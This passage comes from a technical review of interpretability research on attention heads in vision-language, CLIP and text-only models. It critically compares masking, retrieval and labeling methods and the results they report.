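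CogVision's test of how functions depend on each other raises the same problem. CogVision masked the heads for an earlier step in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then checked later steps that the model had answered correctly before the masking.

| Masked heads | Math | Decision-making | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge recall | 50.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Language knowledge recall | 16.7 | 56.3 | 65.2 |
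| Information extraction | 22.2 | 57.9 | 51.6 |
| Low-level visual reception | 27.3 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| High-level visual reception | 34.0 | 64.3 | 54.0 |

The paper interprets this as a hierarchy in which perception and recall support reasoning, and the recall heads affect decision-making especially strongly. But every group of heads had its largest effect on math. A hierarchy could produce these results, since a wrong number early on ruins a later calculation. Heads that are important for every task could also produce them, and the table has no random heads for comparison.

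#### Effects outside the dataset

The researchers also masked the high-level visual heads on OK-VQA, where answering questions about images requires outside knowledge, and the math heads on Clevr-Math, where the questions are sums involving simple objects. They tested 200 questions from each dataset.

| Model | OK-VQA | Clevr-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
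| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma (2B version) | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma (4B version) | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

The paper reports a significant drop in all models, but on OK-VQA accuracy fell sharply in only one of the six. On Clevr-Math it fell sharply in two and rose in one, although both Gemma models started with low accuracy. The visual heads found with CogVision therefore seem to matter much less on a different set of questions, at least in most of these models. OK-VQA was one of the sources for CogVision, so its questions weren't especially different from those used to find the heads.

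In one Clevr-Math example, the function assigned to the heads also fits the error only loosely. The task was to add six purple cylinders to those in the picture. With its math heads masked, the model said there were two cylinders instead of three, then correctly added six and answered eight. The mistake was in counting, which CogVision's definition of math reasoning includes along with arithmetic.

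#### Strengthening heads

Besides masking heads, the researchers shifted the heads' outputs in the direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. Most of the gains were small. In the paper's main example, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on visual knowledge recall rose from 88.5% to 91.7%, which is three more correct answers on 96 test questions. The paper doesn't compare these results with applying the same shift to random heads.

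#### A version for spatial questions

Members of the same group changed the probe in *Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up about spatial reasoning. They allowed each subquestion to have several functions, because locating a dog, for example, requires recognizing it. They also trained one classifier on all the heads together and scored each head by its contribution to the classifier's output.

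This accounts for overlapping functions, but if two heads carry the same information, the joint classifier may rely on only one of them, so the other gets a low score. The new version still attaches the layer average. Masking the heads for spatial perception in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the judged score to 57.7%, compared with 80.0% after masking random heads.

### Would both methods choose the same heads?

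Head Pursuit and CogVision both rank heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but neither compares its ranking with the other's, and no one else seems to have published a comparison. A comparison would be a useful check because the methods have different weaknesses. If a head ranks highly for both number words and math questions, it is less likely to do so only because of a badly chosen word list or the layer average.

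The comparison would need to allow for chance overlap. If Head Pursuit selected 78 of the model's 784 heads for number words and CogVision selected 78 for math, the two sets would share about eight heads by chance. The comparison would also need to use the same token positions, since Head Pursuit measures heads at the image tokens and CogVision at the answer tokens. Kadir and Sonntag found that position alone can greatly change a ranking based on attention scores. Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads, both ranked by attention scores, shared only two of their top 20 in Qwen3-VL-8B, but between 25 and 86 of their top 100 in seven other models.

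Two methods could show low agreement and both be right, because different heads could recognize a calculation and write its result. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which ranks heads by their importance for several tasks, finds that important heads are most concentrated in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The four heads that Basile and colleagues present for Mistral are all in the second half of the network. A method based on output words may favor heads that act shortly before the model chooses a word.

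*Counting Circuits* (2026) ranks heads by their importance for counting, then examines where they attend and which words their outputs favor. Some important heads, which the paper calls cross-modal routing heads, attend mainly to the image but don't write the number. Others, which it calls counting aggregation heads, attend less to the image but write the right number more often. Searching with a list of number words would mostly find the heads that write the count and miss those that bring in the visual information needed to produce it.

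## Comparison with head types in language models

Researchers labeled heads in text models several years before anyone surveyed CLIP. Most labels for text-model heads describe an operation, such as copying an earlier word, while most CLIP labels describe a subject, such as color. This difference could come from the models themselves, or only from how researchers look for roles.

### The main types

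| Type | Test |
|---|---|
| Positional | At least 90% of the time, the strongest attention falls on the same relative position, such as the previous token |
| Syntactic | The strongest attention finds a grammatical partner, such as a verb's object, clearly more often than a guess based on position |
| Rare-word | The strongest attention goes to the least frequent words in the sentence |
| Duplicate-token | The head attends to an earlier copy of the current token |
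| Induction | After "A B … A", the head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next |
| Copy-suppression | The head makes a token that has already appeared less likely |
| Successor | Given "3", the head makes "4" more likely |
| Retrieval | When the model copies an answer from a long text, the head's strongest attention is on the token that the model copies |

The first three tests come from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which studied the 48 heads in the encoders of translation models. Its test for syntactic heads compares each head with a baseline that always chooses the most common relative position. In one model, the best head for finding a verb's object succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline. The best head for finding a noun's adjective succeeded 74% of the time, but it didn't count as syntactic because the baseline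 reached 72%. A single head in the first layer had the rare-word role. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of the sentences tested.

Induction heads, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), depend on an earlier previous-token head. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. The previous-token head stores the information that "Harry" came before "Potter" at the position of "Potter". At the second "Harry", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Potter" and copies it.

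*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* describes a head's score on the retrieval test as the share of the answer's tokens that the head copies correctly. A head scores 0.75 if its strongest attention is on the right token for three of an answer's four tokens. Heads that average more than 0.1 over many texts count as retrieval heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads lowered performance by up to 50% on tasks that require step-by-step reasoning.

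Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, arranged dozens of such types into four stages:

- **Knowledge recalling:** heads bring in facts stored in the model's weights.
- **In-context identification:** heads find relevant parts of the prompt. Positional, syntactic and retrieval heads belong here.
- **Latent reasoning:** heads combine this information. Induction and successor heads belong here.
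- **Expression preparation:** heads strengthen the signal for the chosen answer.

In one example sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. When a language model predicts "Mary" as the recipient, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice, a second group of heads lowers the score of "John", and a third copies "Mary" to the last position.

The stages roughly follow the order of the layers, but Zheng and colleagues based them on an analogy with human problem solving, not on measurements of heads. Retrieval heads and induction heads both copy earlier tokens but belong to different stages.

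Later work has sorted heads in other ways. Ma and colleagues group them by cognitive functions such as recall and decision-making. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) adds membership-testing heads, which detect whether a token has already appeared but don't complete a pattern. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) has the most thorough survey of operations, measuring twelve in every head of one model.

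### Operations and subjects

An operation label describes how a head moves information, and a subject label describes what the information is about. An induction head copies months in a calendar and surnames in a novel, so only an operation label fits it. A head that copied earlier tokens only when they were months could correctly be labeled both "copying" and "months".

Some roles in language models combine an operation with the kind of content it applies to. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) found heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of another word related to it, either by grammar or by a fact about the world. Each head performs this operation only for certain relations.

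The table compares roles in image and vision-language models with the nearest type in text-only models. "Close" means that similar measurements support both roles.

| Image or multimodal role | Nearest text-only type | What the measurements compare | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset heads in vision transformers | Positional heads | Attention to a fixed relative position | Close |
| Heads that match patches by content | Duplicate-token heads | Similarity of content; an identical earlier token | Partial |
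| Visual retrieval heads | Retrieval heads | Attention from the answer to the right region or token | Close |
| Localization heads | Retrieval heads | Compact attention before the answer; attention to the copied token | Partial |
| OCR heads | Retrieval heads | Strongest attention on the right text, in an image or in the prompt | Partial |
| CLIP heads for colors or places | Heads for months or nationalities | Texts or words that account for the head's output | Close |
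| CLIP head for numbers (L23H10) | Successor heads | Texts about numbers; a rise in the next number's score | Absent |
| None reported in the CLIP surveys | Induction heads | Copying what followed an earlier match | Absent |
| None reported in the CLIP surveys | Copy-suppression heads | A lower score for something already present | Absent |

The last row may reflect how TextSpan works more than how CLIP does. TextSpan ranks texts by variance, which doesn't depend on sign. Suppose the first axis stands for "red", and one head writes (2, 0) for red objects while another writes (−2, 0). Both write (0, 0) for everything else. TextSpan would give both heads the same list of texts, although the first adds "red" to the representation and the second removes it. Some of CLIP's color heads could therefore be suppressing colors that other heads have written. Researchers could check this by testing whether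 a head's contribution raises or lowers the similarity to "red" when the picture shows something red.

### Are localization heads retrieval heads?

Localization heads and retrieval heads both attend to the part of the input that a question is about. Retrieval heads are identified by measuring attention from the answer and checking that it falls on the right token, whereas localization heads are selected using attention from the prompt, without checking whether it falls on the right target.

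The original retrieval test also requires the attended token to match the token the model writes. No image patch can meet this condition, because the model has to turn image content into words. A head that finds a dog in an image and a head that copies the word "dog" may attend in similar ways but need different value-output matrices.

The evidence that models depend on retrieval heads is also stronger than the evidence that they depend on localization heads. Park and colleagues' visual retrieval heads resemble retrieval heads more closely in this respect. Removing them makes a model write well-formed boxes in the wrong place, much as removing retrieval heads from a text-only model leaves fluent answers with wrong facts. But the two groups aren't identical, because removing heads selected with the original retrieval test damaged grounding less than removing visual retrieval heads did.

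#### How many heads do text and images share?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, measured the overlap directly in six LVLMs. They hid a sentence or an image among many others, asked about it, and added up each head's attention from the question to the hidden item. They then subtracted the attention the item received when the question was only "N/A", to remove attention unrelated to the question.

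On average, 51% of the top 5% of heads for finding text were also in the top 5% for finding images, compared with 5% expected by chance. When the hidden sentence was a picture of text, the overlap with the heads for ordinary text rose to 79%, so these heads seem to depend more on the content to be found than on whether it arrives as pixels.

The 51% overlap is also higher than it seems, because the lists themselves aren't very stable. When the kind of hidden item stayed the same but there was 16 times as much surrounding material, only 71% of the text heads and 60% of the image heads stayed on the list. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) raises the related concern that fixed lists don't capture how retrieval changes from one generated token to the next.

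Of the 58 top heads for finding text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also top heads in Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it started from. Training on images apparently gave existing retrieval heads a new kind of input more often than it created new heads.

#### OCR heads

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* concludes the opposite about OCR heads, calling them clearly distinct from retrieval heads. Its evidence is the Jaccard similarity of the two groups (the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in at least one group), which was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B.

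These values are low partly because the groups differ in size. In the paper, OCR heads outnumbered retrieval heads by 91% on average. If there were ten retrieval heads and 19 OCR heads, the similarity could be at most 10/19, or 0.53, even if every retrieval head were also an OCR head. At those sizes, a similarity of 0.347 means that seven or eight of the ten retrieval heads are also OCR heads, and 0.133 means that three or four are.

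The removal tests are better evidence for a difference. The table shows scores after removing 20 heads. DocVQA has questions about images of documents, and Natural Questions uses only text.

| Removed heads | Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions | InternVL2-8B, DocVQA | InternVL2-8B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 | 24.2 | 56.6 |
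| Retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 58.9 |
| Random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 | 38.3 | 57.6 |

Removing OCR heads mainly hurt reading from images in both models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, removing retrieval heads hurt both image reading and the text-only task, which fits the estimate that most retrieval heads also read images. In InternVL2-8B, removing them hurt neither task but lowered the score on another text-only benchmark by ten points. Some OCR heads therefore seem to belong to a general lookup system, while others are specialized for images, in proportions that vary between models.

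### How much of the difference comes from the method?

TextSpan can label a head only by subject, because its pool consists of image descriptions. If a CLIP head copied whatever lay to the left of an object, no text in the pool would describe that operation, and the descriptions returned for the head would probably seem unrelated. Tests based on attention, by contrast, can't identify a head's subject. Voita and colleagues' positional test would give the same result for a head that copies only colors as for one that copies everything.

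Two surveys of the language model Mistral-7B show how much the choice of method matters. Basile and colleagues used a method similar to TextSpan and found heads for months, nationalities, politics and numbers. Oskin used passages from four novels and divided the attention of each of the model's 1,024 heads among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Oskin's survey excluded attention to sink tokens, which made up 60% of the total.

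Few heads had one clear operation. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for 23% of the remaining attention, and Oskin classified 1,005 of the heads as diffuse. An operation label can therefore leave out as much of a head's behavior as a subject label does.

The result also depends on how the test defines an operation. Suppose a head always puts 25% of its attention on the previous token and 15% on each of five other tokens. Voita and colleagues' test would count it as a positional head because the previous token always gets the most attention, but Oskin's measure would count it as diffuse. The models also differ. In Voita and colleagues' translation models, the strongest attention weight of every positional head averaged more than 0.8, so those heads would have a clear operation by either measure. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads attended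 almost entirely to nearby tokens.

Even well-known operation labels can depend on the test used to assign them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads in a model that earlier researchers had labeled, and its list of induction heads included only two of their four.

Methods unlike TextSpan also produce subject labels. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) removed heads one after another, measured performance in English and Hindi, and sorted the heads into groups for English, Hindi, both languages, and miscellaneous. This makes it less likely that subjects in language models are just a product of the word lists used to find them.

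The existing labels don't show whether the heads for months in Mistral-7B mostly copy months from earlier in the text, in which case "months" would describe the content being copied, or recall months that appear nowhere in the prompt. Combining the two surveys of the model would help determine which they do.

#### One class token or many positions

Architecture probably explains another part of the difference. Surveys of CLIP describe what late heads add to the class token, and at that position all of these heads mainly collect information from the patches. An operation label such as "copies from patches to the class token" would fit nearly all of them, since they differ in what they collect.

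A language model has to predict the next token at every position, and that token often depends on the order of earlier ones. It helps to attend to the previous token, find an earlier match for the current token, and copy what came next. CLIP is trained to match whole images to captions, not to predict the next patch, so it helps to represent colors, places and objects.

If this explanation is right, operations should be easier to find where image models update many positions. Vision transformers do this for patches, and there they have offset heads that resemble positional heads. But architecture can't explain why CLIP has subject labels, since Mistral-7B has them too, even though it writes at every position. The choice of method is enough to explain the subject labels, while the class token helps explain why operation labels would be less informative in CLIP.

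### Concept heads and repetition heads

The choice of measurement would matter less if the heads chosen by what they write were the same as those chosen by where they attend. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared two such groups in Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model with 5,120 heads. They gave the model sequences of seven words or symbols and asked for the eighth. Each sequence followed one of eight abstract patterns. For example, "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" follows the pattern AAABAAA, and the answer is "risk".

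To find concept heads, the researchers used 1,200 sequences with English words, German words or symbols, and some sequences included multiple-choice options. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for sequences with the same pattern, whatever the words or format.

Repetition heads attend to the repeated symbols, such as the A's in the example. For each pattern, the researchers recorded how each head distributed its attention over the seven positions, then compared this with a template. They made the template by averaging a group of heads whose outputs resembled brain recordings of people doing the same task.

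The 150 heads with the highest concept scores and the 130 with the highest repetition scores had only nine heads in common. That is more than the four or so that two random groups of these sizes would share, but no more than their similar depth would produce. Both groups come from the middle layers, the concept heads from layers 22 to 39 and the repetition heads from layers 16 to 35. If each group were spread evenly over its layers, they would share about 12 heads by chance.

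Across all the heads, the two scores still had a correlation of 0.45, so heads that attend to repetition also tended to write more about the pattern. Depth could again explain some of this correlation. The two groups are the ends of two continuous rankings, so their overlap depends on the cutoffs.

Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0% but did not damage the concept representation. The concept heads' outputs became slightly more consistent between the two answer formats, and a classifier could still identify the pattern from them every time. The classifier couldn't have detected a small loss, because it was also perfect after every other removal. Still, the repetition heads don't appear to supply the information that the concept heads write.

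The study also included function-vector heads, chosen by their estimated effect on the right answer, and novelty heads, which attend to the symbol that appears only once. The researchers removed each group from 17 models and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

| Heads | Basis of the ranking | Largest extra loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | Effect on the answer | 42.6 |
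| Concept | What they write | 20.7 |
| Repetition | Where they attend | 11.2 |
| Novelty | Where they attend | 0.3 at most |

In this comparison, where a head attended was the poorest guide to its importance. The function-vector heads and novelty heads attended to the unique symbol in many of the same patterns, so attention alone couldn't identify which heads were necessary.

The extra loss for repetition heads may partly reflect their depth, because the random heads came from the whole network. In Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers also drew random heads from the same layers as the repetition heads. Removing 25 of these random heads lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 5.5 for all 130 repetition heads, so each repetition head seems to matter less than a typical head at that depth.

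These results support treating "writes about X" and "attends to X" as separate claims about a head. They are weaker evidence about subjects and operations, because an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA isn't a subject like color, and the study didn't use an image model.

### Sparsity, depth and redundancy

Papers often report that a small share of heads performs a given role, but many of these percentages aren't comparable. Park and colleagues chose to remove 20 heads from models with 784 or 1,152, so their visual retrieval heads make up 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads. The usual figure for retrieval heads, about 3% to 6%, is the share that pass a threshold. By one rule, 45% of CLIP's late heads have a clear theme, which measures how many heads are easy to label.

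Li and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they use one measure for text and images. In every model and task they tested, between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half the retrieval score, so retrieval is concentrated in few heads for both. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* also applies the same threshold to text and images. It finds more OCR heads, which suggests that reading from images is somewhat less concentrated than copying text.

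Heads that look up information lie at similar relative depths in Park and colleagues' models and in Mistral-7B, roughly from the middle of the network to two thirds or slightly more of the way through. Park and colleagues' top 20 heads are between layers 14 and 20 in their two 28-layer models and between layers 17 and 24 in their two 36-layer models. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, Oskin found 13 heads that reliably help predict the next word by copying from earlier text, all between layers 15 and 22. CLIP's labeled heads are in the last few layers, but the researchers looked for them only there, so their depth can't be compared with these figures.

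For redundancy, it matters whether the model can adapt to the loss. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality. But they trained the model further as they removed heads, so the remaining ones could take over. Positional and syntactic heads were among the last to go. (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reverses this result, describing positional heads as among the least important.)

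Michel, Levy and Neubig (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, 2019) removed heads without further training, which is closer to the experiments on CLIP. They found that many heads were unnecessary and that some layers could work with only one. Removing a single one of the 144 heads in the language model BERT usually made little difference. Lin and colleagues found similar results for a CLIP model with the same number of heads, although they weakened each head's attention instead of removing the head.
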